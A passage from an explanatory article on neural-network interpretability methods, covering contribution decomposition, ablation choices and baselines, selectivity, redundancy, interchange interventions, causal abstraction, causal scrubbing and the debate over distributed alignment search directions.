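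They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the contributions instead of the activations. Each of its features, or modes, is a group of channels that tend to contribute together. They call the whole method CODEC, for contribution decomposition. Its modes corresponded more closely to image classes than modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers, although both autoencoders reconstructed their data about equally well (R² of 0.85 for contributions and 0.84 for activations).

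To test the modes, Melander and colleagues removed the channels with the largest weights in them. For the class "black widow", removing 2 per cent of the channels greatly lowered accuracy on that spider and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise black widows but little else. Across classes, these effects took fewer channels when the channels were selected by contribution than when they were selected by activation. The test photographs came from the same set used to compute the contributions, which may inflate the results of both methods but would not explain why contributions did better.

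CODEC also outperformed activations on ViT-B, a transformer for images, but removing channels worked less well there than in convolutional networks. In models of the retina, the modes provided hypotheses about which groups of simulated cells drive the output cells at a given moment, which biologists could test in living tissue. For language models, Melander and colleagues studied only how the method scales.

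A large contribution identifies a unit worth explaining and the direction of its effect, but it doesn't explain the unit, because a single number for the whole route from unit to output leaves out the steps in between. The modes for images used only positive contributions, so they also omit units that cancel something, such as the conjunction unit.

### Why weights are hard to interpret alone

Many different sets of weights compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer along with all their connections leaves the function unchanged, so a neuron's position in the layer has no meaning. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 also leaves the function unchanged. The neuron from the opening example had an activation of 2 and fed a later neuron through a weight of 2. After rescaling, its activation is 20 and the later weight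 is 0.2, so their product is still 4. Comparing raw weights can therefore mislead, even among the inputs to one neuron, because each input could have been scaled differently. Comparing the contributions w_j x_j avoids this problem, because rescaling an input doesn't change its contribution.

Rescaling also affects the effective encoders. Multiplying w_up by 10 and dividing the neuron's output vector by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but it makes w_up + w_gate point almost entirely along w_up. Scaling w_up and w_gate to length 1 before combining them removes this ambiguity.

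A weight's importance also depends on the values its input takes across texts. Suppose one input has a weight of 5 and equals 1 on one text in 10,000, while another has a weight of 0.5 and equals 1 on half of all texts. The second input accounts for about 25 times as much of the variance in the pre-activation. But on the rare texts where the first input equals 1, it contributes 5, while the second contributes at most 0.5. Which input belongs in the explanation depends on which texts the explanation is meant to cover.

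Small weights can also matter together. A thousand contributions of size 0.01 add up to 10 if they all have the same sign, but typically to about 0.3 if their signs are random. A list of the largest contributions cannot distinguish these cases, so it should also include the sum of the contributions it omits. Researchers can also train networks in which most weights are zero, which shortens the list.

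Explaining a deeper unit requires explaining more of its inputs too. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises this problem for InceptionV1's car neuron, which combines window, wheel and car-body features from the previous layer. That description doesn't explain how the network detects a wheel, or how much of the neuron's activity would remain if one kept only those three connections. The paper's method removes connections all the way back to the pixels and measures how well the unit's activations are preserved at each level of pruning.

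Curve detectors were a favourable case because they are only a few layers from the pixels. In 2020, Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 out of 10,000 InceptionV1 neurons quite well, including around 80 per cent of those in the early layers. Polysemantic neurons make the later layers harder. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five, one weight stands for 25 possible connections. The weight alone does not show which of them the network uses.

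## Replacing the activation to see whether the network uses it

A derivation from the weights can show exactly how a unit becomes active without showing that any later computation depends on it. To test this, researchers replace the activation with another value and measure how much the output changes. The result can change completely depending on the replacement value.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, uses four kinds of replacement.

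| Replacement | Value written in | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | Does the output depend on what the unit normally supplies? |
| Mean ablation | The unit's average over a separate set of inputs | Does the output depend on how this activation differs from the average? |
| Resampling | The unit's value on another input | Does the output depend on anything that differs between the two inputs? |
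| Patching | The unit's value on a source input chosen for its content | Does the output move towards the answer for the source input? |

Suppose that inputs come in two equally common kinds, P and Q, and that two units each feed the output with a weight of 1. Unit A takes the value 2.6 on P and 2.4 on Q. Unit B takes 5 on P and 0 on Q. Both average 2.5. On a P input, the replacements lower the output by these amounts:

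| Value written in | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 2.6 | 5 |
| The average, 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| The value from another P input | 0 | 0 |
| The value from a Q input | 0.2 | 5 |

Zero ablation makes both units look important, although A's activation hardly differs between P and Q inputs. Resampling from another P input makes both look unimportant, so the replacement activation has to come from an input that differs in the property of interest. Mean ablation sets B to 2.5, a value it never takes, so later units may respond abnormally.

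The least harmful replacement varies between networks. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found that fixing a unit at its average harmed their image classifiers more than fixing it at zero, so they used zero. This may be because their networks used ReLU, and a ReLU unit that is inactive on most inputs outputs zero far more often than it outputs its average.

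### What to compare the effect with

Almost any damage to a network can lower its performance, so the effect of a replacement should be compared with a baseline, usually the same replacement applied to the same number of random units from the same layers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) silenced nine neurons in the language model Gemma 3 4B whose activity helped predict whether its answers to trivia questions were false. Accuracy fell from 0.496 to 0.472, a statistically significant drop. But silencing random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 0.482, so more than half of the drop was not specific to the chosen neurons. The significance test compared silencing the chosen neurons with leaving the model intact, so it does not show whether the 0.010 difference between the chosen and random neurons is reliable.

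Random units can be too easy a comparison, because many are barely active and zeroing them changes almost nothing. A harder comparison uses units that are very active but have a low estimated effect. As with contributions earlier, the estimate is the activation multiplied by the rate at which the output changes with it. If zeroing these units does little, the size of the disturbance alone cannot explain the effect of zeroing the chosen units.

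Neither comparison shows whether a unit carries information about the particular input. To test that, the experimenter needs replacement values from inputs with different content, as with units A and B.

Sometimes one input contains both the test case and the comparison. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) describes a transformer that fills in number puzzles and has neurons for cells in which only one digit fits. On 1,000 boards with two such cells, the researchers replaced the activations of the neurons for the cell the network was about to fill with their averages. The logit of the correct digit, which is the network's raw score for it, fell by 11.4. The logit for the other cell's digit rose by 0.66, whereas general damage to the network would have affected both cells.

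### Twelve neurons that passed the usual checks

In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered ten two-option questions about capital cities, with options such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, the logit of the correct letter minus that of the other letter, and chose 12 neurons from two layers. Six had the largest measured effects when zeroed, and the other six had the next largest estimated effects. Yavuz replaced activations only at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

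Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27 per cent, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers left it unchanged. The neurons' individual effects added up almost exactly to their joint effect. The pattern held when Yavuz rephrased the questions, and zeroing the same neurons lowered the margin by 24 per cent on ten new questions. The same neuron had the largest effect on every question, even after Yavuz swapped the two options. Someone might well conclude from these results alone that the 12 neurons help the model recall capitals.

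Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, which changed the margin by at most about 1 per cent. The result was much the same whether or not the two questions had the same correct letter, and mean ablation had no effect either.

This is because the activations are nearly constant. Their median size was 2.53, but on any one question a neuron's activation typically differed from its average by only 0.12. If the effect is proportional to the change, a change of 0.12 should move the margin by about 27 × 0.12/2.53, or 1.3 per cent. These neurons act much like a bias, so zeroing them removes an input the model receives on every question in the set. Selecting neurons by their zero-ablation effect favours this kind of neuron, because setting a large constant activation to zero is a large change.

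The null result from resampling applies only to information that varied between the questions. All the questions had two options, followed the same three worked examples and required an answer at the same point. The 12 neurons might carry information about any of these shared features, and replacing their activations with values from ordinary prose might reveal it. In Yavuz's second study, which used two-step questions, resampling from other questions did damage the answer.

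### Selective units and important units

It is tempting to think that a unit which responds to only one kind of thing must matter more than one with mixed responses. Morcos and colleagues tested this in image classifiers, using the index

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on its favourite class and μ_rest is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 6 on cats and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. A unit with no preference scores 0, and a unit that is active on only one class scores 1.

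One study measured each unit's importance by zeroing it and recording how much the loss rose. In a small network for handwritten digits, selectivity and importance had a rank correlation of only 0.095. In a convolutional network for photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Each unit in this network was a whole feature map, meaning one kind of neuron at all positions in the image. Selective units were also no more important than others in a larger network trained on ImageNet.

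Part of this may come from averaging the loss over all classes. Suppose removing one unit raises the loss by 1 on a single class out of ten, and removing another raises it by 0.2 on every class. The average loss rises by 0.1 in the first case and 0.2 in the second, so the unselective unit looks twice as important, even though removing the selective one raises the loss on its class five times as much. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy class by class and found that a few units dominated the accuracy on particular classes (*Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, 2026).

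Other studies disagreed about whether selectivity is beneficial. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes a replication in which removing units one at a time reproduced the earlier result, but removing many together suggested that selectivity was beneficial. In a study by Ukita, removing units with a strong preference for one edge orientation did more harm than removing those with a weak preference. *Selectivity considered harmful* suggests that relying on single-unit removal may explain the conflict.

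Ablation cannot show whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place, because a trained network can rely on a selective unit even if it could have learned to do without one. Leavitt and Morcos investigated this question by penalising selectivity during training, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes. In a follow-up study, they found that networks with less selectivity were more robust to naturalistic corruption of their inputs.

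*Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity* (Dipani and Ratan Murty, 2026) identified units in image networks that preferred faces, bodies or scenes, then used the networks' activations to predict brain scans of people looking at photographs. Leaving out all the selective units hardly harmed the predictions, while using only those units made them much worse. Hu and colleagues cite this as evidence that selectivity is a poor guide to task importance, but the task here was predicting human brain activity, not the task the networks had learned. Dipani and Ratan Murty also fitted a new predictor after leaving units out, so it could compensate by using the remaining units differently, whereas an ordinary ablation leaves the later weights unchanged.

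*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports contrary evidence from language models. The researchers ran separately trained models on the same text and paired neurons that were each other's closest match in activity. Neurons with such a partner tend to be more selective, and increasingly so in larger models. In Pythia-160M, 2,672 of the 36,864 neurons (7 per cent) had a partner in GPT-2. Zeroing them harmed the model's predictions far more than zeroing equally many unpaired neurons from the same layers, which the researchers drew at random five times.

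This does not contradict the results for single units, since removing thousands of neurons at once leaves less of the network to take their place. However, the control matched the neurons by layer but not by activation size. If the paired neurons have larger constant activations, zeroing them would do extra harm for the reason Yavuz found, and resampling would help separate the two explanations.

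### Why removing a unit may change nothing

When units are redundant, one of them can contribute to the output even though removing it alone changes nothing. Suppose units a and b both equal 1, and the output is y = s − ReLU(s − 1), where s = a + b. The output levels off at 1, so it stays at 1 if only one unit is set to 0 and falls to 0 if both are.

In self-repair, another part of the network changes its activity in response to the ablation. Suppose that y = a + b and b = ReLU(1 − a), and that a is normally 1, so b is 0. Zeroing a raises b to 1, so y stays at 1. If the experimenter zeroes a and also holds b at its original value of 0, y falls to 0, which reveals the contribution of a.

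When a unit is ablated, other parts of the network can make up for the loss. Yavuz cites Wang and colleagues, who found backup attention heads that take over when the main ones are ablated, and McGrath and colleagues, who found later layers compensating for ablated ones. Dropout, a common training technique, can encourage such redundancy. It switches off a random share of units at each step, so a network does better if it keeps information in several places. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers with dropout shares of 10 to 30 per cent, and the classifiers lost little training accuracy as long as the share of ablated units stayed below the dropout share. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels deteriorated much faster than networks trained on true labels.

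A unit's effect may also be partial and confined to a few inputs. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examined learned features in GPT-2 that respond to particular names, using prompts that the model must complete with the right name. Ablating a feature means subtracting its contribution, z_j d_j, from the activation vector. Removing one feature lowered the margin by an average of 0.67 logits on prompts where its name was the answer, and by almost nothing on others. Removing five features together lowered the average margin over all the prompts only from 3.71 to 3.47, and the model still got 98.4 per cent right. A given feature does nothing on most of the prompts in that average, so it makes sense to measure a unit's effect on inputs where the unit is active.

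*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) describes a language model with 125 million parameters in which some units multiply two quantities between 0 and 1, so that each has a logical form such as "A and not B". One unit separates punctuation and common function words from content words, yet removing it changed the loss by less than 0.001 nats. An increase of 0.001 nats is like multiplying the probability of each correct token by 0.999.

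Oskin then removed the feature from the layer's entire output. If d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, this means replacing each output vector h with

h − (h·d)d

which deletes whatever any unit had written along d. The loss rose 148 times as much as it did for a random direction, and the damage was greater at function words. For a feature that marks sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228. Oskin concludes that a unit's activity can be good evidence that the network is using a feature even if the unit itself is dispensable, and that in a redundant network one should ablate directions instead of units.

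A random direction is a weak baseline for these ratios. The vectors have 768 coordinates, so a random direction captures on average 1/768 of a vector's squared length. Removing a direction that carried a fifth of the layer's squared activity would take away about 150 times as much, whether or not the network used it. A fairer test would compare d with another direction that carries the same amount of activity. The redundancy is easier to accept. Removing the logical units from all layers at once raised the loss by 5.16 nats, while the increases from removing them one layer at a time add up to about 3.5 nats. However, removing as many randomly chosen ordinary units raised the loss by 4.63 nats, so most of that damage was not specific to the logical units.

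An intervention can mislead when the experimenter measures the wrong output. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) scored attention heads in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The reasoning usually states the answer before the model gives it as final, so removing most heads barely affects the final answer's probability, even though the heads matter for the reasoning. When Mishra pruned a 1.5-billion-parameter model using scores from the answer tokens, its accuracy on school maths problems was 27.6 points lower than when the scores came from the reasoning tokens.

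### Effects too small to measure one neuron at a time

Mishra also checked whether the importance of single neurons replicates by dividing the texts into two halves, ablating the same neurons on each half, and comparing the two rankings of neurons by their effect on the loss. An agreement score of 1 means the rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they agree no more than expected by chance.

| Neurons ablated together | Agreement between halves |
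|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Larger groups agreed at above 0.8. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024 nats, smaller than the 0.0001 nats produced by a sham change about the size of a rounding error. Rankings of single neurons in this model therefore mostly reflect noise.

Mishra attributes this partly to neurons cancelling one another out. In 50 groups of 100 neurons, ablating the whole group raised the loss in 90 per cent of cases, but the effects of ablating each neuron separately added up to a negative number in all 50. The failure to replicate is better established than the cancellation, because a sum of 100 effects that are each too small to measure may consist largely of rounding errors. A slight bias in the rounding would make all 50 sums negative.

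Some single neurons do have reliable effects: one ranked first on all ten of Yavuz's questions. But Yavuz searched two whole layers for the largest effects and measured one specific margin, whereas Mishra's result concerns typical neurons and the average loss over long passages of reasoning. Yavuz also repeated the first study with more precise arithmetic, because the lower-precision logits were too coarse for single neurons. Anyone who reports a small effect should therefore run a sham change to find the measurement floor, and repeat the ranking on fresh inputs. If an effect is below the floor, it is better to ablate a larger group of neurons or a direction.

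### Why a large effect leaves the role open

If an effect is large, specific and repeatable, the output depends on the unit under that replacement. The unit's role is harder to infer, partly because ablation can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* points out that the network was trained with the neuron present.

Suppose a unit a always has a value close to 2.5, and a later unit computes c = ReLU(2 − a). In normal use, c is always 0. Zeroing a raises c to 2. If c lowers the score of the correct answer, the experimenter sees a large effect that comes from c, which plays no part in the normal calculation. Resampling avoids this problem because it uses values that a takes in normal use. It can still create combinations of values that never occur, for instance when two units always agree and the experimenter replaces only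 one.

Changing the nine neurons that Cavus and colleagues studied may disturb the network in general. If the neurons together promoted false answers, silencing them and doubling their activations should move accuracy in opposite directions. Instead, accuracy fell both times, to 0.472 with the neurons silenced and to 0.490 with their activations doubled. The second drop is small, but it does not support the idea that false answers increase and decrease with these neurons' activations.

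Even a perfectly clean ablation can suggest the wrong role. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. In an exact simulation of its 3,510 transistors, they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether the processor could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games.

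The processor's transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and none is dedicated to Donkey Kong. Removing one can still stop only Donkey Kong, because that game needs an operation that the other two do not. By the standards of an ablation study, this effect is large and specific, with the other two games serving as controls. Jonas and Kording expect that such a finding would not generalise to further games.

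"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" suggests that removing transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation, because the experiment would then have isolated one function. In a neural network, researchers can instead use interchange interventions, which substitute a value and check whether the output changes as the unit's proposed role predicts.

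## Testing the role the explanation assigns to the unit

If an explanation assigns a unit a role, we can use it to predict what the network will output when the unit takes its value from a different input. The earlier network with the conjunction unit, y = x₁ + x₂ − 4a, outputs 1 on a text with only the first property and 0 on a text with both. An experimenter can run the first text but give the unit its value from the second, a = 0.5. If the unit's role is to cancel the sum, y should fall by 2 to −1, and it does. The network never outputs −1 on an ordinary text, so someone without an account of the unit's role would have little reason to expect this result.

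### The interchange intervention and its score

This test is an interchange intervention, which uses the same operation as patching. It runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the unit's value with the value it takes on another input, the source. The tester must use the explanation to predict the new output in advance, whereas an ablation study measures how much the output changes. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base-source pairs on which the output matches the prediction.

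Huang and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the prompt "The year after Y is" and the claim that a neuron represents years:

1. Check that the model completes the prompt correctly for every year in the test, so that a failure cannot come from the model's ignorance.
2. Run the source prompt, "The year after 2000 is", and save the neuron's activation.
3. Run the base prompt, "The year after 2023 is", but overwrite the neuron's activation with the saved one.
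4. Compare the answer with 2001, which is what the model should give if the neuron supplies the year it adds one to.

| Answer to the base prompt | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 2001 | The model uses the year that this neuron carries |
| 2024 | The model does not take the year from this neuron, or not from this neuron alone |
| Some other year, such as 1987 | The neuron affects the answer, but not in the role proposed |

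An ablation study could count the last row as a success, because the output changed.

IIA needs a baseline, since some pairs match the prediction even if the swap does nothing. One of Huang and colleagues' tasks has the model complete "Alice didn't come because" with "she". If half the names call for "she" and the experimenter pairs them at random, the base and source have the same answer in about half the pairs, so neurons with no effect would score about 50 per cent. The experimenter can either use only pairs with different answers or report the score of random neurons on the same pairs.

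### GPT-4's descriptions as claims about roles

Huang and colleagues applied the test to the descriptions GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They grouped the descriptions into six concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 neurons. For each concept, they wrote two tasks that depend on it. For numbers, one task was to complete "The hiking trail stretches for 2 miles" with the distance in kilometres, and the other was to compare two years. Each task had 256 pairs of prompts.

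Because a layer may spread a concept over many neurons, the researchers swapped neurons in groups, from the top 1 per cent of a ranking up to all of them. They compared three rankings. The first used GPT-4's confidence that the concept described the neuron. The second used correlation, favouring neurons that were active on the concept's tokens and inactive on the other tokens in the test prompts. The third was random.

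On most tasks, the neurons selected using GPT-4's descriptions did about as well as random ones, while those with the highest correlation did much better. GPT-4's selections beat random neurons only for numbers, and even there they were far behind the correlation ranking. In the first layer, the top 20 per cent of neurons by correlation accounted for 80 per cent of the effect.

The comparison favours the correlation ranking, which used the test prompts themselves. GPT-4's ranking is also of little use once the group extends beyond the neurons whose descriptions mention the concept. GPT-4 linked 13 per cent of neurons to numbers but only 0.3 per cent to expressions of time, and a group that small may have been unable to change an answer whatever its role. This might partly explain why numbers were the exception. Even so, reading the descriptions would usually not have helped someone decide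 which neurons to edit.

The correlation result also complicates the contrast between prediction and mechanism. Activity on the right tokens helped identify which neurons mattered, but GPT-4's verbal summaries of that activity mostly did not.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. They regard success on even one task as strong evidence for a role. A failure is weaker evidence against it, because the model might use the neuron in some other task, but each further failure makes the role less plausible.

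### Describing a feature by its effects

GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from texts that activated the neurons, so it had no information about what the neurons did next. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, compared descriptions of this kind with descriptions based on a feature's effects. They used two ways of finding the effects:

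- Vocabulary projection multiplies the direction that a feature adds to the residual stream by the matrix that the model uses to score tokens. The highest and lowest scores show which tokens the feature would promote or suppress if nothing in between changed its contribution.
- Token change fixes the feature's activation at a high value on 32 random prompts and lists the tokens whose logits change most.

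A language model then turns the list of tokens into a description.

The inputs that activate a feature can differ a lot from the output it promotes. One of the paper's examples is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but when it was amplified, the model wrote about war. These two facts together, but neither alone, suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" where it is a metaphor, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". A blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, adds a feature that is most active on words such as "Inauguration" and "Election" and promotes "day", "week" and "year", which would help the model write "election year".

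Gur-Arieh and colleagues scored every description in two ways. For the activity test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. For the effect test, they amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model read the description and picked which of the three sets of texts matched it, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

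The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed for sparse autoencoder features from the residual stream of Gemma-2 2B and for MLP neurons from Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, two of the groups in the study.

| Basis of the description | Gemma features, activity | Gemma features, effect | Llama neurons, activity | Llama neurons, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top activating texts | 56.6 | 49.2 | 85.6 | 36.9 |
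| Vocabulary projection | 50.1 | 56.5 | 71.2 | 45.8 |
| Token change | 44.7 | 54.9 | 74.0 | 43.8 |
| Raw data from all three | 66.6 | 64.9 | 86.2 | 41.8 |
| All three descriptions joined | 57.7 | 66.9 | 84.9 | 44.6 |

Descriptions based on activating texts predicted activity better, while those based on outputs predicted effects better. For the Gemma features, combining the two kinds worked best on both tests. For the Llama neurons, the combinations did no better on effects than vocabulary projection alone, and every method was within 13 points of guessing. The neurons' high activity scores are probably not comparable with the features' scores. A neuron's activation is rarely exactly zero, so even an irrelevant description would pass about half the time. A sparse feature is often zero on all ten sentences, which counts as a failure.

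Six graduate students rated descriptions of 100 features, and their ratings showed the same overall pattern. A separate comparison covered 100 Gemma features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The input-based and output-based descriptions were similar for 41 per cent of these features and had no clear connection for 13 per cent. For the rest, one description supplemented or generalised the other.

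The effect test is weaker than an interchange test because the experimenter sets the feature to a chosen value instead of one it takes on another input. The test shows what the feature can do when amplified, but at ordinary values the feature may do less or something else. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not distinguish between promoting a concept and suppressing it, which are opposite roles. For learned features, the results of editing the output need to be compared with results from partly random autoencoders, which on some layers edit about as well as trained ones.

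### Causal abstraction

An explanation often assigns roles to several units. One can write it as a small program and state which part of the network corresponds to each of the program's variables. For the conjunction network, the program might compute a variable A, which is 1 if both properties are present and 0 otherwise, and then output x₁ + x₂ − 2A. The variable A corresponds to the unit's activation a, with A = 1 matching a = 0.5.

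The program is a causal abstraction of the network if changing the network and then translating the result into the program's variables gives the same values as translating the change first and then making it in the program. The values must match for every possible change and for all the program's variables, not only its output. The idea comes from research on causal models, and Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford have applied it to neural networks since 2020.

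Checking the full condition requires an explicit translation for each variable, which researchers rarely have. Interchange interventions don't need one. The experimenter runs the same source input through the network and the program, copies the resulting values from each into its own run on the base input, and compares only the final outputs. In the simplest case, the year test, the program has one variable, the year, and one step, adding one.

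This shortcut ignores intermediate values, so a score of 100 per cent does not prove that the program is a causal abstraction. Erik and co-authors give an extreme example in a comparison of such methods on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. If a network's output is always the same, a program with the same constant output passes, however many invented steps it contains.

Swapping units one at a time can also fail to reject a false explanation, for much the same reason that removing one of two redundant units can leave the output unchanged. Erik and co-authors give an example in which the output follows the majority of five units, and conclude that any swapping method must allow several swaps at once.

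### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, uses the same swaps to test whether information that should be irrelevant under the explanation can be discarded. If a unit carries only a certain piece of information, replacing its activation with one from any other input that agrees on that information should not change the output.

If the conjunction unit detected x₁, its values on any two texts with x₁ would be interchangeable. To test this, the experimenter runs a text with both properties, on which y is 0, and replaces the unit's value with its value from a text with only x₁. The activation falls from 0.5 to 0 and y rises to 2, so the claim that the unit detects x₁ is false. The correct description, "active when both properties are present", passes the test because it allows only swaps that leave the unit's activation unchanged.

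| | Interchange test of a causal abstraction | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the experimenter swaps values | In the network and the program | In the network only |
| Which source inputs the test allows | Any | Those that leave the program's variables unchanged |
| What counts as a pass | The two outputs agree on each pair | The network's average output stays the same |
| A bad explanation that can pass | One with invented steps that do not affect the output | One that treats every detail as important |

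The last entry under causal scrubbing is a loophole. An explanation that treats all the information in every activation as important allows no swaps, so the test cannot refute it. An interchange test would reject an explanation that merely stores the input and so fails to predict the right output. Averaging creates another loophole, because swaps that raise the output by 1 on half of the inputs and lower it by 1 on the other half leave the average unchanged.

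Causal scrubbing is usually stricter in that it makes a separate copy of a shared unit for each path from input to output, so each path can carry information from a different text. This can reveal failures that swaps in the original network would miss, but the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

Each method can accept explanations that the other rejects, so neither is strictly more demanding. Erik also doubts that the strictest test is always best, because to pass it, an explanation may have to include so much of the network that people can't use the explanation.

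### Success through a dormant pathway

If the unit is a direction instead of a neuron, the experimenter replaces only the part of the activation vector that lies along it. With v as a direction of length 1, and x_base and x_source as the activations on the two inputs, the patched activation is

x_base + (v·x_source − v·x_base) v

Researchers often find v by training. Distributed alignment search (DAS), from Geiger and colleagues, adjusts a direction until patching along it produces the predicted outputs. Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that such a direction can pass this test even if the network doesn't normally use it.

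They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x and comes entirely from h₃. The value h₁ varies with the input but isn't connected to the output. The value h₂ is connected to the output but is dormant, meaning that it is the same on every input. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a successful patch should change the output from 1 to 5.

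| Patch along | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ and h₂ equally, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The mixed direction produces the predicted answer because h₁ differs between the inputs and h₂ affects the output. In normal use, h₂ stays at 0 and the information travels through h₃.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The prompt mentions Mary and John going to a shop and stops just before naming the person John gave some milk to. The model fills in "Mary". Earlier work had shown that some attention heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name, here John, and that later heads use it to avoid copying that name. Patching in the signal from a sentence with the names in the opposite order should therefore make the model predict "John". Makelov and colleagues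 used DAS to find one direction in the residual stream, which carries the signal, and another in an MLP layer between the two groups of heads. Earlier work had found that this layer plays no significant part in the task.

They measured the percentage of the model's preference for "Mary", in logits, that each patch removed. A figure above 100 per cent means the model prefers "John" on average. They then repeated each patch using only the part of the direction that can affect later computation. This part is easy to find for the MLP because the layer's 3,072 neurons write into only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the layer's output.

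| Patch | Preference removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |

The MLP direction depends on its disconnected part, while the residual stream direction hardly does. Patching the whole MLP activation even makes the model slightly more confident in "Mary". Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a strong effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect did not require anything the layer had learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating parts of a network.

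### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information. They also show that the test with the connected part can give the wrong result. In the three-value network, only changes along the output weights, (0, 2, 1), affect the output, so the connected part of the h₃ direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching with it gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject the one direction that everybody agrees is right.

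That result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. Scaling it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues say would strengthen their case, weakens it in this network. The patched values become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. The dormant mixture also gives 5 after rescaling, because its connected part points the same way, so the test accepts both directions. Without rescaling, the output falls well short of 5 for both. This network has only one output and therefore only one connected direction, so we cannot judge from it how well the test works in GPT-2, where the MLP writes to 768 dimensions.

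Wu and colleagues object to the evidence from GPT-2 because they consider an intervention that flips 4.2 per cent of answers a failure. In other work, they routinely see much higher accuracies, such as 85 per cent. They also point out that a patch could remove half of a preference by moving a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025, which makes no meaningful difference. But GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1 on these sentences, and removing 46.7 per cent of that preference, measured in logits, leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. This is a substantial change for one layer, though not enough to support the claim that the direction controls the answer.

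They also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed the facts a model gave, such as the city the Eiffel Tower is in. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only produce the one answer it was trained to produce. This criticism is fair, but it does not apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

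The remaining disagreement is about what counts as a part of the network. Rotating the coordinates of the three-value network puts the dormant mixture in the place of h₃, so that it looks like the natural pathway. Makelov and colleagues accept this but answer that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work, so an explanation should not mix their activations freely.

The two groups agree more about how to judge an explanation than their titles suggest. Neither accepts the MLP direction as an account of how GPT-2 handles the names, and Wu and colleagues also found the position signal in the residual stream when they repeated the experiment. A test of a trained direction should therefore check that it flips answers on new examples, and should include patching the whole component. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, through which everything from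 earlier layers has to pass. A single neuron is less vulnerable to this problem, because the value that varies with the input is the same one that the later weights multiply.

### When the translation does the computing

Aligning a network with a program requires a rule that translates activations into the program's variables. For a neuron, the rule may just rescale the activation, and for a direction it is a weighted sum. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out that the definition of causal abstraction allows any rule. They prove that, under reasonable assumptions, for any neural network and any algorithm, some rule aligns the two.

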